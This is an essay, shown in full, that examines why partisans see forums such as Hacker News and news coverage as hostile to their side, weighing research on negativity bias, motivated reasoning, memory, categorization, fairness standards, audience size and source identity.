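In the formula, the shared page mainly changes the true odds. To a reader with a skew of 4, a group where only 10 per cent of posts are hostile will seem about 31 per cent hostile, which is tolerable. An evenly split site will seem 80 per cent hostile to the same reader.

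Dang also thinks that meeting opponents is more of a shock on a shared site. On Twitter, people often see an opposing view because a friend has quoted it indignantly, and they can share the friend's indignation. On Hacker News, readers may enjoy someone's comments on the programming language C++ for years, then find that the person is an enemy on something more important. Users also come from many countries, so a remark that is conventional where its writer lives can look extreme to a reader elsewhere. Dang says that hurt users have emailed him to ask why the site is not what they thought it was.

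He concludes that Hacker News seems unusually quarrelsome because, unlike most sites, it keeps everyone in one shared space. That is possible, but he compares it with other sites only through his own impressions, and his theory of uneven noticing applies to those too. As a moderator, he presumably notices unfair attacks on Hacker News more than most people do.

One of his users, thosakwe, pointed out that a community may seem to have held together partly because some people left. Many of thosakwe's friends had quit because they found the threads alienating. Dang agreed that this was a problem. It is also a problem for the formula, because if one side leaves more often, the true odds shift against its remaining members and their complaints about being outnumbered become more accurate.

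Another user said almost any thread, on any subject, seemed to have a well-written dismissive comment at the top. Dang partly agreed, since people rush in to object and others upvote indignation. Neither gave a count, but dang said most threads do not start that way, partly because moderators push such comments down, and he suspected the user was remembering the worst ones.

Dubach's *65% of Hacker News Posts Have Negative Sentiment, and They Outperform* reports that sentiment-classifying software rated nearly 65 per cent of a sample of posts as negative. The negative posts averaged 35.6 points, against 28 for the whole sample. The analysis doesn't show whether negativity attracted the votes or controversial subjects attracted both, but in either case high-scoring posts tend to get more readers.

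A fan of almost any product could then accurately remember seeing a lot of criticism of it. Google's admirers and Apple's admirers could both truthfully report that the prominent posts were against them. This explanation fits less well when two sides are in dispute, because each side welcomes attacks on the other. If angry posts about Israel and angry posts about the Palestinians both rise, each side sees more friendly posts as well as more hostile ones.

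### Does bad news get more attention?

To explain uneven noticing, dang points to negativity bias, the tendency for bad things to attract more attention and have more effect than equally good ones. There is a lot of evidence for this bias, though much of it concerns material rather unlike a forum.

*Negativity Bias in Media Multitasking* (Kätsyri, Kinnunen and colleagues, 2016) reports a fairly close test. In it, 38 Finnish students watched short news clips on a television while tweets about the stories appeared on a tablet. Some tweets were positive about the subject and some negative, and separate raters had judged the two kinds equally intense. Afterwards the students recognised about 82 per cent of the negative tweets and 78 per cent of the positive ones.

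The researchers also tracked the gaze of 17 students. During cheerful news, the students spent 33 per cent of their viewing time on the tablet when the tweets were negative and 26 per cent when they were positive. During gloomy news the figures were 29 and 28 per cent, too close to count as a difference.

These ratios are far below the 2 in the worked example. Viewing time is not quite the same as the chance of noticing, but if the noticing ratio were 33 to 26, an evenly split forum would look 56 per cent hostile. With the recognition scores, it would look about 51 or 52 per cent hostile. But the experimenters had told the students to memorise everything, and when people take in nearly 80 per cent of the positive messages, the ratio can't go much above 1.25 even if they catch every negative one. Forum readers skim past most messages, so their ratio could be higher.

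Other eye-tracking studies found a similar tendency. Castellanos-Chacón, Arias-Otero and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of stimulus emotional content on gaze pattern*, had 122 people look freely at pictures and found that they fixated on negative ones sooner and for longer. *The Impact of Online Reviews on Consumers’ Purchasing Decisions* found that shoppers spent longer on negative reviews than on positive ones, which is sensible because a bad review may save them from a bad purchase. But *Challenging the negativity bias in affective scene viewing* reports that early attention depended mainly on whether a picture had social content, while negativity mattered more at later stages of processing. Forum posts are all social, so friendly ones may also catch attention early.

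The evidence on impact is similar. *Cross-national evidence of a negativity bias in psychophysiological reactions to news* (Soroka, Fournier and Nir, 2019) measured people's bodily reactions to news stories in 17 countries. On average, negative stories produced higher skin conductance, a sign of arousal, and more variable heart rates. The University of Michigan Institute for Social Research's *News consumers differ widely in their preferences for negative or positive content* reports that the difference was not statistically significant in every country and varied greatly between individuals. *Replicating and Extending Soroka, Fournier, and Nir* (Dubèl, Schumacher and colleagues, 2024) repeated the test in the Netherlands and found what it calls suggestive evidence for the skin-conductance result, but participants said the positive news had aroused them more.

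Negativity bias may arise partly because most everyday experiences are pleasant, so unpleasant ones stand out. Sperlich and Unkelbach's *(No) Valence Asymmetries in Evaluative Conditioning* reported experiments on this with 785 people. According to In-Mind's *Negativity Bias*, participants saw neutral shapes alongside pleasant pictures, such as puppies, or unpleasant ones, such as spiders, and then rated the shapes. Pictures of either kind had an especially strong effect when they appeared with only one shape in five.

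If forum posts work like this, the weights in the formula depend on how common hostile and friendly posts actually are. A rare hostile post would weigh heavily in a friendly community, but on an evenly split forum neither kind would stand out for being rare. On a mostly hostile forum, the rare friendly post would be more memorable, which is the opposite of what dang describes. However, liking a shape is very different from having an opinion of a website.

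A second set of experiments, with 1,200 people, is more relevant to his remark that a few posts can settle someone's opinion. Participants rated a group after seeing either one or four of its members paired with a pleasant or unpleasant picture. Seeing one member affected the rating as much as seeing four. This was equally true of pleasant and unpleasant pictures, so the result supports the idea that people generalise hastily but doesn't explain why forum users would generalise in a hostile direction.

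Memory might tilt each side's picture of a forum toward the negative. Chicago Booth's *Why Negative News Sticks in Our Minds* reports three psychologists' suggestion that negative information attracts attention because it is more distinctive than positive information, which tends to be alike. On a forum, people who agree with a post may write much the same thing, while its critics each find a different fault. In experiments reviewed in *‘A fiction author can do anything, we’re bound by the facts’*, people also recalled more from stories with negative events, and ambiguous events became negative over a chain of retellings. A forum's reputation could worsen in this way among people who have hardly read it.

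This research leaves a gap in dang's explanation, because "negative" in these studies mostly means unpleasant to everyone. A furious attack on Google is negative in tone, but welcome to someone who dislikes Google. If angry posts simply attracted more attention, Google's fans and critics would both remember the attacks and agree that the site was anti-Google. For the two sides to form opposite pictures, posts have to stand out to readers because those readers find them unwelcome.

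### Arguing with unwelcome posts

Experiments on arguments come closer to this, because some participants agree with an argument and others disagree with it. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, recruited students who had already given their opinions on seven issues, including the death penalty. About a month later, 54 of them rated one short argument for each side of each issue while a computer recorded how long they took. They spent longer on the arguments they disagreed with, raised more objections to them and judged them weaker.

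Edwards and Smith's explanation is that reading any argument automatically brings related beliefs to mind. If the argument conflicts with those beliefs, the reader also deliberately searches memory for something to undermine it, and whatever they find counts against the argument in their final judgement. People produced more thoughts about unwelcome arguments than about welcome ones. This is evidence against the rival explanation that people simply have more material stored for their own side, because in that case the numbers should have been about equal.

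Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, used more heated material, taken from interest groups and party platforms. In two studies, with 126 and 136 students, participants rated four arguments for and four against gun control or affirmative action. The researchers repeatedly told the students to be objective, but the students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger and argued mentally against opposing ones. The bias in the ratings was clearest among students who felt strongly or knew a lot about politics. Edwards and Smith likewise found that emotional conviction changed the size and form of the bias. Dang's claim that stronger feelings make the skew worse therefore has some experimental support.

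Later research suggests that the bias is about equal on both sides, at least in American politics. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto et al., 2018) pooled experiments on how partisans evaluate information and found an average correlation of .245 between people's politics and their judgements, with no real difference between liberals (.235) and conservatives (.255). Uneven noticing could still produce opposite pictures of one forum if one side were more biased, but those pictures are easier to explain if neither side is much more biased than the other.

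None of these experiments measured what people thought of the place where they had read the arguments. The step from one to the other is less simple than it looks, because the participants gave unwelcome arguments *less* credit. A reader might spend two minutes demolishing a comment, decide that it was worthless, and remember it for weeks as typical of the site. The comment would then have very little weight as evidence about gun control and a lot as evidence about Hacker News. That seems plausible, since extra thought often helps memory, but these studies did not test it. (Direct tests of whether partisans recall hostile content better have given less encouraging results.)

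Part of Taber and Lodge's study suggests an opposite effect. Participants saw a board of 16 hidden arguments, labelled by source, and could open eight. Although told to be even-handed, they tended to choose sources on their own side. Forum users who choose threads this way will see a larger share of friendly posts than the site has overall, which would shrink or reverse the skew. Taber and Lodge describe the wider evidence for such selective exposure as uncertain. If it does occur, it would be easier on a site divided into groups than on one with a single front page, which fits dang's complaint about Hacker News.

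People may also need less evidence for a conclusion they already favour. Decision Science News describes a 1992 experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez in which participants turned over cards to learn about a student. They stopped after a few cards when they disliked him, but when they liked him they kept looking for something that would let them say something nice. A user who already dislikes the moderators may likewise conclude that they are biased after two or three removed comments, whereas a user who trusts them would want to see more.

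### Headwinds and tailwinds

In 2016 Shai Davidai and Thomas Gilovich published seven studies of a pattern they called the headwinds/tailwinds asymmetry, which resembles dang's account more closely than negativity bias does. A cyclist is aware of a headwind the whole way but soon forgets about a tailwind. People notice obstacles because they have to overcome them, but they can benefit from advantages without thinking about them.

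In two of the studies, opposing sides made incompatible complaints. Democrats and Republicans each thought the electoral map favoured the other party, and football fans paid disproportionate attention to the difficult games on their own team's schedule. A study of siblings found something more like the relative hostile media effect. Gilovich told Milkman (2026), in *What we overlook when pursuing our goals and why it matters*, that people generally agree parents are harder on the eldest child, but eldest children believe it much more strongly.

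In the last study, which is the closest to a dispute with moderators, academics thought that journal reviewers, grant panels and tenure committees were harder on them than on people in other branches of the same field. The study also linked this sense of unfair treatment to a greater willingness to endorse morally questionable behaviour. Dang had a similar worry in 2020 when he warned the angry user not to use a feeling of bias as a reason to break the rules.

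Gilovich described to Milkman an experiment in which nobody had a side. People did two kinds of task, one more annoying and time-consuming than the other, and then overestimated what percentage had been the annoying kind. Coleman points out in *How the “Headwinds/Tailwinds Asymmetry” Shapes Your Thinking* that this suggests the asymmetry is more than a way of flattering oneself, because what takes effort also comes to mind more easily. Of all this research, the experiment comes closest to the "frequency" part of the formula, since the participants misjudged a proportion that the experimenters knew. But the annoying tasks did take longer, so someone who was thinking of how they had spent their time would not have been far wrong.

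*The Privileges We Do and Do Not See* (Smith, Davidai and Gilovich, 2025), a follow-up of seven studies with 1,526 people, found an exception that matters for forums. People noticed and remembered those who had helped them more than those who had hurt them, but they overlooked help from circumstances, such as their background or personal traits. The researchers link this difference to a social norm of acknowledging people who help, which does not apply to a lucky background.

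Friendly posts come from people, so a user might well remember the stranger who defended them in a hostile thread, although the notice-dislike account predicts that they would remember the attackers more strongly. But much of the support on a forum is less personal. Upvotes have no names attached and moderators' approvals are practically invisible, so these are the tailwinds that the theory predicts people will miss.

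A related experiment, though not a replication, helps to separate the effect of access to information from that of self-interest. In *The contribution of sensory information asymmetry and bias of attribution*, participants compared the effort of tasks they performed with that of tasks they only watched, sometimes in a recording of themselves. The difference between doing and watching biased their judgements, and the bias did not differ significantly between watching themselves and watching someone else. It averaged only about 1.6 per cent of a participant's maximum effort in the main analysis. If the same holds for moderation, users could overrate their own penalties because they know them at first hand, but an effect that small would not lead anyone on a balanced forum to believe that moderators "always" penalise their side.

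## Do partisans remember hostile content better, or judge content differently?

Dang's notice-dislike account depends heavily on users remembering the posts they dislike. After the Beirut experiment, Vallone and colleagues similarly wondered whether partisans pay more attention when a programme attacks their side, or remember the attack better because they are annoyed that nobody on screen answers it forcefully. They couldn't tell, because they had not tested the students' memory of particular items.

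Later researchers did test memory and found that, on the whole, partisans seem to remember friendly material at least as well as hostile material, which fits poorly with dang's explanation. The hostile impression must then come at least partly from something else, and psychologists have mainly considered two other possibilities.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

Selective recall means remembering hostile content better than friendly content. If partisans do this, they should list more hostile than friendly items on a memory test. But if a researcher shows them a particular sentence in the text, the two sides should agree about whom it favours.

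Selective categorization means classifying neutral or mixed content as hostile to one's side. For example, a news report might say, "The talks collapsed after both governments rejected the terms." Two opponents could remember this sentence equally well, yet each could see it as hostile to their side because each blames the other government for the collapse. They should then score the same on a memory test but label the sentence differently.

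According to *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication*, this second explanation draws on social judgment theory, which Muzafer Sherif and Carl Hovland set out in 1961. The theory divides the possible positions on an issue into those a person accepts, those they reject and those they have no strong view about. People who care a great deal about the issue reject a wider range of positions. Suppose positions run from −5 to 5. A mild supporter of one side, at 2, might reject only statements below −2, while a committed supporter, at 4, might reject everything below 1. The committed supporter would then reject a neutral statement, at 0, but the mild supporter would not.

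When the two sides apply different standards, as in the Beirut study, they disagree only about what a fair report would have said. Vallone and colleagues derived this from biased assimilation, the habit of accepting evidence that supports one's views at face value while scrutinising evidence that contradicts them. Someone who has done this for years will sincerely believe that most of the reliable evidence supports their side, so a report that gives both sides equal time will seem to them to misrepresent the evidence.

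| | Memory of the content | Labels given to the same items | Idea of a fair mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective recall | More hostile items than friendly ones | The sides agree | The sides agree |
| Selective categorization | No skew | Each side calls more items hostile | The sides agree |
| Different standards | No skew | The sides agree | Each side expects more for itself |

The table describes pure cases, and a single reader could do all three things.

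### What partisans remembered

Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken (1994), in *The Causes of Hostile Media Judgments*, showed television news about the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and about abortion to people on both sides of each issue. They then tested the viewers' memory of the coverage and asked how biased it was. The Middle East partisans thought it was biased against them, as in the Beirut study, but the abortion partisans were much less consistent.

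Arpan and Raney (2003), in *An experimental investigation of news source and the hostile media effect*, studied the question in sport. They gave 203 people the same balanced story about their home-town college football team and told each person it came from the home-town newspaper, a paper in a rival university's town, or a paper in a neutral town. Readers perceived less hostility when they thought the story came from the home-town paper. In 2004 Kathleen Schmitt, Albert Gunther and Janice Liebhart compared all three explanations by studying supporters and opponents of genetically modified food.

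In 2012, the communication researcher Scott Reid pointed out that partisans in two of these studies had recalled more material supporting their side than opposing it. Selective recall predicts the reverse, as does the simplest form of the notice-dislike account, in which people think a forum is hostile because the hostile posts are the ones they remember.

*Do Attitudes Affect Memory?* explains that social psychologists had usually expected people to defend their attitudes by better remembering information that agrees with them, an idea called the congeniality hypothesis. A meta-analysis found this effect only inconsistently, so neither friendly nor hostile material is reliably remembered better.

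In *Why counterattitudinal messages are as memorable as proattitudinal messages*, Eagly and colleagues (2000) report three experiments in which participants read or heard messages about abortion or about gay people serving in the military. Participants disapproved of the messages they disagreed with but remembered them just as well as those they agreed with. This was true for activists and non-activists, for one-sided and two-sided messages, and whether the memory test came soon afterwards or two weeks later.

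The two-week delay matters for forums because a reputation such as "that site hates us" lasts much longer than a laboratory session. If partisans forgot hostile messages more slowly than friendly ones, the difference might not show in an immediate test but would be more likely to show after two weeks.

Eagly and colleagues also found signs that people remembered hostile messages partly because they had argued against them. Taber and Lodge's students, who spent their effort finding flaws in arguments they disliked, might therefore have remembered those arguments quite well. But in Eagly's experiments, arguing against hostile messages seems only to have made them as memorable as friendly ones. So a reader who mentally argues against an opponent's comment may remember it no better than an ally's comment that they simply enjoyed.

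These experiments don't rule out that partisans notice hostile posts more than friendly ones. Participants in a memory experiment generally see all the material the researcher intends, but forum users could skip most of the friendly posts and still have an even-handed memory of what they read. The experiments are evidence against the further claim that people remember the hostile posts they have read better than the friendly ones.

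People can also remember things that did not happen. Hennessey, Feinberg and Wilson (2021), in *How political partisanship can shape memories and perceptions of identical protest events*, showed everyone the same 87 seconds of footage from a Women's March protest. Supporters of Donald Trump recalled more destructive acts, such as breaking windows and burning things, than other viewers did, and many of those acts had not happened. People who remembered such acts were more likely to think the protesters extreme, and those who thought them extreme tended to oppose their cause more.

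Like the football fans in *They Saw a Game*, these viewers were recalling their opponents' conduct, not judging whether the footage was slanted. Their errors also favored their own side by making the other side look worse. The study is therefore weak evidence that partisans collect grievances against whoever produced the material, but it does suggest that a user who lists a forum's outrages from memory may include a few that never occurred.

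### What partisans made of it

The *Handbook* counts both the Beirut study and the 1994 study as evidence for different standards. It then reports that selective categorization was the most viable explanation in more stringent tests, beginning with the one on genetically modified food. This is the usual conclusion in the field, but it has two problems.

In Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken's study, viewers on each side tended to class particular items as favouring their own position, which should have made the coverage seem friendlier to them. The Middle East partisans still called the coverage hostile, so something else must have outweighed how they had classed the individual items.

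Reid raised the second difficulty, objecting that the question used to measure categorization was nearly the same as the one used to measure perceived bias. If a researcher asks people how much of an article went against their side, and also whether the article was biased against their side, the answers will go together, but one hardly explains the other.

Litovsky's experiment with an article about a knife attack in Israel gives some support to this objection. She asked eight questions about specific features, such as the headline and word choice, and five about the article as a whole. Everyone could see the text while answering the specific questions but not the general ones. People who answered the specific questions first rated the bias of those features at 3.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 10, while those who answered the general questions first rated it at 3.9.

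The increase was clearest for the headline and the photograph, which anyone could check by looking at the page. So an overall verdict can change how people label the details. If that also happens when partisans classify the contents of an article, researchers who find hostile labels alongside a hostile verdict may wrongly conclude that the labels led to the verdict. In the other direction, answering the particular questions first lowered the overall rating only from about 4.7 to 4.1, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

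The friendly labels of 1994 and the hostile ones of 2004 might be compatible. If Reid is right, the 2004 measure captured something close to an impression of the whole article, while Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken asked about specific items. People could judge individual sentences fairly generously and still feel that the whole is biased against them. This is only a guess, however, because the studies also used different issues and different kinds of news.

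### A verdict reached beforehand

Memory and labels did not seem to explain the hostile verdicts in 1994. Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken could instead account for them with people's attitudes to the issue together with their existing beliefs about media bias. A viewer who is sure that television news is against Israel can judge a programme to be against Israel without remembering any particular sentence from it.

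The *Handbook* calls this heuristic processing, meaning that people use a rule of thumb instead of reading closely. It cites a 2003 study by William Eveland and Dhavan Shah in which Republicans' belief in media bias was related to their conversations with like-minded people. Similarly, users might hear from allies on another site that Hacker News moderators are hostile before those moderators have acted on any of their comments.

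The football story fits this explanation, since only the name of the newspaper changed. But the *Handbook* points out that expecting bias could affect readers in two ways. They may rely on the name instead of reading carefully, or the name may make them read the same sentences as hostile. Their overall verdict would look the same either way, but in the second case the prior belief causes selective categorization and is not an alternative explanation to it.

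### Did checking the text help?

Another way to test selective recall is to let people consult the article while they rate it. If they find it hostile because they forget its friendly parts, they should find it less hostile with the text in front of them. People did give lower ratings with the text available, 3.1 compared with about 4.6 without it, and Litovsky interprets this as some evidence for selective recall.

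The comparison is weaker than it looks because two things changed at once. The people who gave the lower ratings had the text, and they were also answering narrow questions. People may find it hard to call a headline biased because it is short and contains little to object to. Litovsky herself proposes the missing condition, in which people would judge the whole article while holding it.

Her sample also had few partisans. Only 27 people called themselves pro-Israel and 10 pro-Palestinian, and most of them did not rate the issue as very important. The gap between the two kinds of question was similar for people who had taken a side and people who hadn't. Selective recall is supposed to affect partisans, so a gap that is about as large among neutral readers probably has another cause.

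Litovsky also gave a short quiz on the facts of the article. Among those who rated the article's particular features first, people who did well on the quiz rated its bias 2.7 on average, and people who did badly rated it 3.6. Forgetting can't directly explain this, because everyone could look at the text while they answered. Perhaps the low scorers had read less carefully throughout and were relying on a general impression.

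Readers complained most that the article had left something out. They gave missing information an average rating of 4.4, the highest of the eight features, and slanted language 3.0, the lowest. Of the 38 people who were fairly sure that something was missing, 23 said the omission hurt the Palestinians and 8 said it hurt Israel. These readers were looking at the article and comparing it with one they thought someone should have written. Their complaint is closer to a difference in standards than to a failure of memory, though most of them were not strong partisans.

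A careful reading can't settle a complaint that a thread ignores what really matters, because the two sides disagree about what matters. Someone can check a complaint that a thread is full of insults by going back and counting them.

### Why the verdict cannot identify its cause

Most studies of the hostile media effect end with a rating of bias, but it is hard to tell from the rating what produced it. For example, in an invented forum of 100 posts, 30 are hostile to side A, 40 are neutral and 30 are friendly. A supporter of A who reads and remembers every post and labels each one correctly will find that half of the posts that take a side are hostile.

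Now suppose that this reader remembers every post perfectly but classes half of the neutral ones as hostile. Of the 80 posts that now seem to take a side, 50 look hostile, or 62.5 per cent. A supporter of B who does the same with the neutral posts also gets 62.5 per cent, and both could even be complaining about the same 20 neutral posts.

Other mistakes lead to the same figure. Someone who labels every post correctly but forgets 12 of the 30 friendly ones remembers 30 hostile posts and 18 friendly ones, so 62.5 per cent of the posts they remember are hostile. Someone who remembers and labels every post correctly would also arrive at 62.5 per cent if they gave each hostile post one and two-thirds times the weight of a friendly one.

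Different standards work through the other half of the comparison. In simplified form,

complaint = hostile share perceived − hostile share thought fair

The first three readers think a fair forum would be evenly split, so each sees 12.5 percentage points too much hostility. A fourth reader perceives the even split accurately but thinks side A has the better case and that only 37.5 per cent of posts should oppose it.

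| What the reader does | Hostile share perceived | Hostile share thought fair | Complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classes 20 neutral posts as hostile | 62.5% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| Forgets 12 friendly posts | 62.5% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| Gives hostile posts extra weight | 62.5% | 50% | 12.5 points |
| Expects side A to do better | 50% | 37.5% | 12.5 points |

Readers who find a forum hostile for different reasons might tick the same box on a questionnaire. The balance a reader considers fair could easily be far from 50:50. A reader who thinks the truth is 80:20 in favour of A will see 30 points too much hostility in a 50:50 forum, even if they read every post accurately. An opponent who thinks it is 80:20 in favour of B will see the same excess on the other side. If the forum moved to 70:30 in favour of A, the first reader would still find it 10 points too hostile.

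The memory results fit the notice-dislike account poorly, but they don't rule it out. Reid suggested that people might recall few hostile items yet give them more weight, which nobody had tested at the time. Suppose someone remembers 15 friendly posts and only 10 hostile ones. If each hostile post weighs two and a half times as much as a friendly one, the forum again seems 62.5 per cent hostile.

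That would save the half of dang's account that he calls impact, but not the claim that people have more hostile posts in mind. Labelling could have a similar effect. A reader who remembers all 30 friendly posts and only 24 of the hostile ones, but also counts 20 neutral posts as hostile, will think that about 59 per cent of the opinionated posts are against them. Both readers remember more friendly posts than actually hostile ones, yet are left with an impression of hostility.

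### What an experiment would have to measure

Vallone and colleagues wrote in 1985 that researchers would need to examine how people attend to, remember and evaluate specific items of information. As the invented forum suggests, evaluation can be split into how people label an item, how much weight they give it and what standard of fairness they apply. Later studies have measured some of these, but not all five in the same people.

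To measure attention, Du and colleagues tracked the gaze of their Korean and Chinese students in 2026 during the two TikTok clips about the war in Ukraine. Koreans who looked longer at the people in the Chinese clip tended to rate the Chinese outlet as less hostile afterwards. The predicted hostility score was 2.9 for those who looked at the people for about three seconds and 0.4 for those who looked for about seven. There was no such relation among the Chinese students.

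That analysis doesn't test whether hostile material attracts attention, because the people on screen were mostly part of the background. The direction of cause and effect is also uncertain. Students who were less suspicious of the outlet to begin with may have been more willing to look at the people it showed, and the analysis did not adjust for their earlier ratings. To test whether partisans notice hostile content more than other content, researchers would have to track how long both sides look at posts that neutral judges have already classified as hostile, neutral or friendly.

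A memory test would need to mix invented posts with the real ones. Otherwise, a reader who simply assumes the forum was hostile will seem to remember hostile posts very well. Suppose a reader claims to recognise 80 per cent of the real hostile posts and 70 per cent of the real friendly ones, but also 50 per cent of the invented hostile posts and 20 per cent of the invented friendly ones. This reader is better at telling real posts from invented ones when the posts are friendly, even though the results for real posts alone would suggest better memory for hostile ones. The Hennessey study suggests that such false recognition is a real possibility.

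Participants should label each post while looking at it, so that forgetting can't affect the labels. Half should label the posts before giving an overall verdict and half afterwards, because a verdict can influence how people judge the details. Comparing the two groups would show how much the verdict affects the labels.

The weight people give a post is harder to observe, and asking them how much it mattered would probably produce another version of their complaint. Researchers could instead show different groups versions of a thread that differ in one post, replacing a neutral post with a hostile one for one group and with a friendly one of equal strength for another. If the hostile replacement moved the verdict by half a point and the friendly one moved it by a fifth of a point, the hostile post carried two and a half times as much weight as the friendly one.

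The standard of fairness is the easiest to measure, but researchers have to ask about it before people see the thread. They could ask what share of posts a fair discussion would give to each side, and what participants already believe about the forum and its moderators. If someone says beforehand that 80 per cent of the posts should agree with them, and then finds a 50:50 thread slanted, their standard explains the complaint. Since the question might prompt people to count each side's posts, another group should go through the experiment without being asked it.

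## When do partisans see hostility, and when do they see support?

Partisans often see balanced news coverage as hostile to their side but balanced evidence as supporting it. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper had people with opposing views on the death penalty read the same mixed research findings. Both sides thought the findings supported them, an effect called biased assimilation. Ross and Lepper were also two of the three psychologists behind the Beirut experiment, in which both sides thought a mixed set of news reports supported their opponents.

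McLeod et al. (2017), in *Thinking about the media*, suggest that people may treat research findings as part of reality and a news story as somebody's version of it. A death penalty supporter can claim a crime statistic for their own side, but a reporter's summary of the debate makes them wonder what was left out. This may explain some of the difference, but it can't explain the several cases researchers have found where the text stays the same and only the supposed author or publisher changes.

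### Who else will read it?

Gunther and Schmitt (2004), in *Mapping Boundaries of the Hostile Media Effect*, gave people on both sides of the dispute over genetically modified food the same text. Some thought it was a national newspaper article, and others a college student's essay. According to UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences' *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?*, the readers included researchers who favoured the technology and members of a food cooperative that opposed it. Partisans on both sides who thought they were reading a newspaper article saw it as slanted towards their opponents, while neutral readers called it fair. Partisans who thought they were reading an essay did not see this hostility, and on some measures they saw the text as favouring their own side.

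Gunther and Schmitt attribute the difference to the size of the audience. Someone reading a student essay thinks mainly about their own opinion and looks for support for it. Someone reading a national newspaper also thinks about all the other readers, whom they consider easier to mislead, and watches for anything that might sway those readers toward the wrong side. People do seem to worry more about others than about themselves. In a 2020 poll that Litovsky cites, 69 per cent of Americans were more concerned about bias in the news other people were getting, and 29 per cent about bias in their own.

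A larger audience makes a slanted article more harmful without making it more slanted, so the hypothesis must also assume that worry about other readers changes how partisans interpret the words. *The Oxford Handbook of Political Communication* describes this change using social judgment theory: as the apparent audience grows, partisans reject a wider range of statements, until even neutral ones seem hostile.

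The 2004 experiment also changed two things at once, because a newspaper article has more readers than an essay and a different kind of author. Gunther and Janice Liebhart varied these separately in 2006. According to Litovsky, the hostile perception disappeared when the audience was small or the author was a student, but there was strong evidence of it when the author was a journalist or the circulation was national. This can't hold for every combination, since a student's article with a national circulation would have to seem both hostile and not hostile. Most likely, author and audience each shifted people's judgements. If so, audience size explains only part of the 2004 result.

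A 2009 experiment gave the hypothesis weaker support. Gunther, Liebhart and Miller recruited 152 people who were Native American or sympathetic to Native issues. They read an article about genetically modified wild rice that was presented as having a small, medium or large circulation. As predicted, the larger the circulation, the less friendly the article seemed. Overall, though, readers tended towards assimilation, seeing the article as supporting their side. The researchers called hostile perception and assimilation "two ends of the same continuum". On that view, a larger audience moves readers towards the hostile end, but many may still see the article as supportive or neutral.

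The *Handbook* reports other limits. A 2012 study found that audience size made no difference to people without a side, or to partisans reading something slanted in their favour. In a 2010 study of an election, partisans saw less hostility as the race became less competitive. That fits the idea that they worry about other people's votes, but they may have lost interest.

The hypothesis fits less well with the newspapers and programmes people choose for themselves. In *The Friendly Media Phenomenon*, Goldman and Mutz used national surveys from the 1990s in 11 countries, with between 966 and 3,534 respondents in each. They compared respondents' own political preferences with the party that the newspaper they read most often and the television news they watched most often each seemed to favour. When people saw any favouritism, it was mostly towards their own side. Many of these outlets had very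 large audiences, so a large audience is not enough to make news seem hostile.

This doesn't contradict the Beirut experiment, because the survey respondents had chosen their news and the students hadn't. It is also compatible with the relative effect. Goldman and Mutz point to an American study from 1998 in which Republicans were more likely than strong Democrats to think their newspaper favoured Bill Clinton. But most people who saw favouritism in their newspaper thought it favoured their own candidate.

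### Who is speaking?

How hostile an outlet seems depends on which side it appears to belong to, as well as on the size of its audience. In Arpan and Raney's study, football fans were less suspicious of their home-town paper than of a rival town's. The *Handbook* describes a stronger example from 2007, in which Indonesian students read an article about conflict between Muslims and Christians. They thought it was biased against Christians if they believed it came from a Muslim newspaper, and against Muslims if they believed it came from a Christian one.

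Nieman Lab, a journalism website, describes a similar experiment by William Youmans and Katie Brown. They showed Americans a clip from Al Jazeera English, a news channel based in Qatar, with either its own logo or CNN's. People who saw the Al Jazeera logo rated Al Jazeera as more biased than they had before watching, while those who saw the CNN logo rated CNN as less biased than before.

Scott Reid explains such results with self-categorization theory, which describes how people think of themselves as members of groups. A person might be a Republican, an American, a nurse and a Catholic, and which of these they have in mind changes with the situation. When one identity is foremost in their mind, they think of themselves as a typical member of that group and pay more attention to how it differs from others. They also judge a speaker partly by whether the speaker belongs to that group.

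This predicts that people will see more bias when something reminds them of their party, and less when something reminds them of an identity they share with their opponents. It also predicts that the same words will seem more hostile to them from an outsider than from a member of their own group.

Reid tested the first prediction by asking American students about their politics and about bias in the news media. All of them answered the same questions, but the introduction came in three versions. A neutral one simply asked for their views of the media. Another described how polarized Republicans and Democrats had become, and a third contrasted the American media with those of other countries, mentioning Al Jazeera. In simplified form, the analysis fits a line for each group:

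perceived bias against Republicans = *a* + *b* × how conservative the student is

In all three groups, the more conservative students were, the more bias against Republicans they saw. The slope of this relationship (*b*), which would be zero if liberals and conservatives agreed about the media, was largest among students who had read about party differences. It was slightly smaller among those who had read about America and the rest of the world than in the neutral group.

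Each student read a randomly assigned introduction, so the three groups should have had similar news habits, yet a single paragraph still changed how far the two sides disagreed. However, the paragraph about parties also said that Republicans and Democrats see many issues in the media very differently, which may have hinted at the answer Reid expected.

The second experiment used a dry report of opinion polls for the 2008 presidential primaries, with facts such as Rudy Giuliani's 14-point lead over John McCain among Republicans. Reid attributed the figures to either a Republican or a Democratic think tank. Readers thought the report favoured the side it supposedly came from, and those who identified strongly with a party saw more favouritism, even when it was towards their own party. That second finding is hard to explain if partisans only see bias against their own side. It suggests that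 group loyalty makes people quicker to look for favouritism, and that they use their view of the source to judge which side it will favour.

For the third experiment, Reid used a scathing review of Michael Moore's film *Fahrenheit 9/11*, which opened by calling the American left humourless and self-righteous. He told some readers that the reviewer belonged to a Democratic think tank and others that the reviewer belonged to a Republican one. Republicans thought the review fairly neutral whichever affiliation they were given. Strong Democrats who believed a Democrat had written it thought it slightly favoured the Democrats. They presumably took it as friendly advice, and probably few would have done so if they had believed the reviewer was a Republican.

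### Loyalty to a group, or strong opinions?

Group loyalty and strong opinions usually go together, but the 2009 wild rice study measured them separately. Readers who identified more with the group saw the article as less favourable, while those with more extreme attitudes saw it as more favourable. Social judgment theory predicts the opposite for extreme readers, since they should reject more of what they read. The UPS study found a similar pattern for group ties, with managers and union members seeing hostility where mere sympathisers did not.

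McLeod and colleagues describe a later study of the abortion dispute, by Tilo Hartmann and Martin Tanis, that also supports Reid. Only people who identified with the pro-choice or pro-life camp saw hostile coverage, and they saw more of it if they thought their camp had the lower social status. This could help explain why opposing groups both feel mistreated, since each may think it has the lower status.

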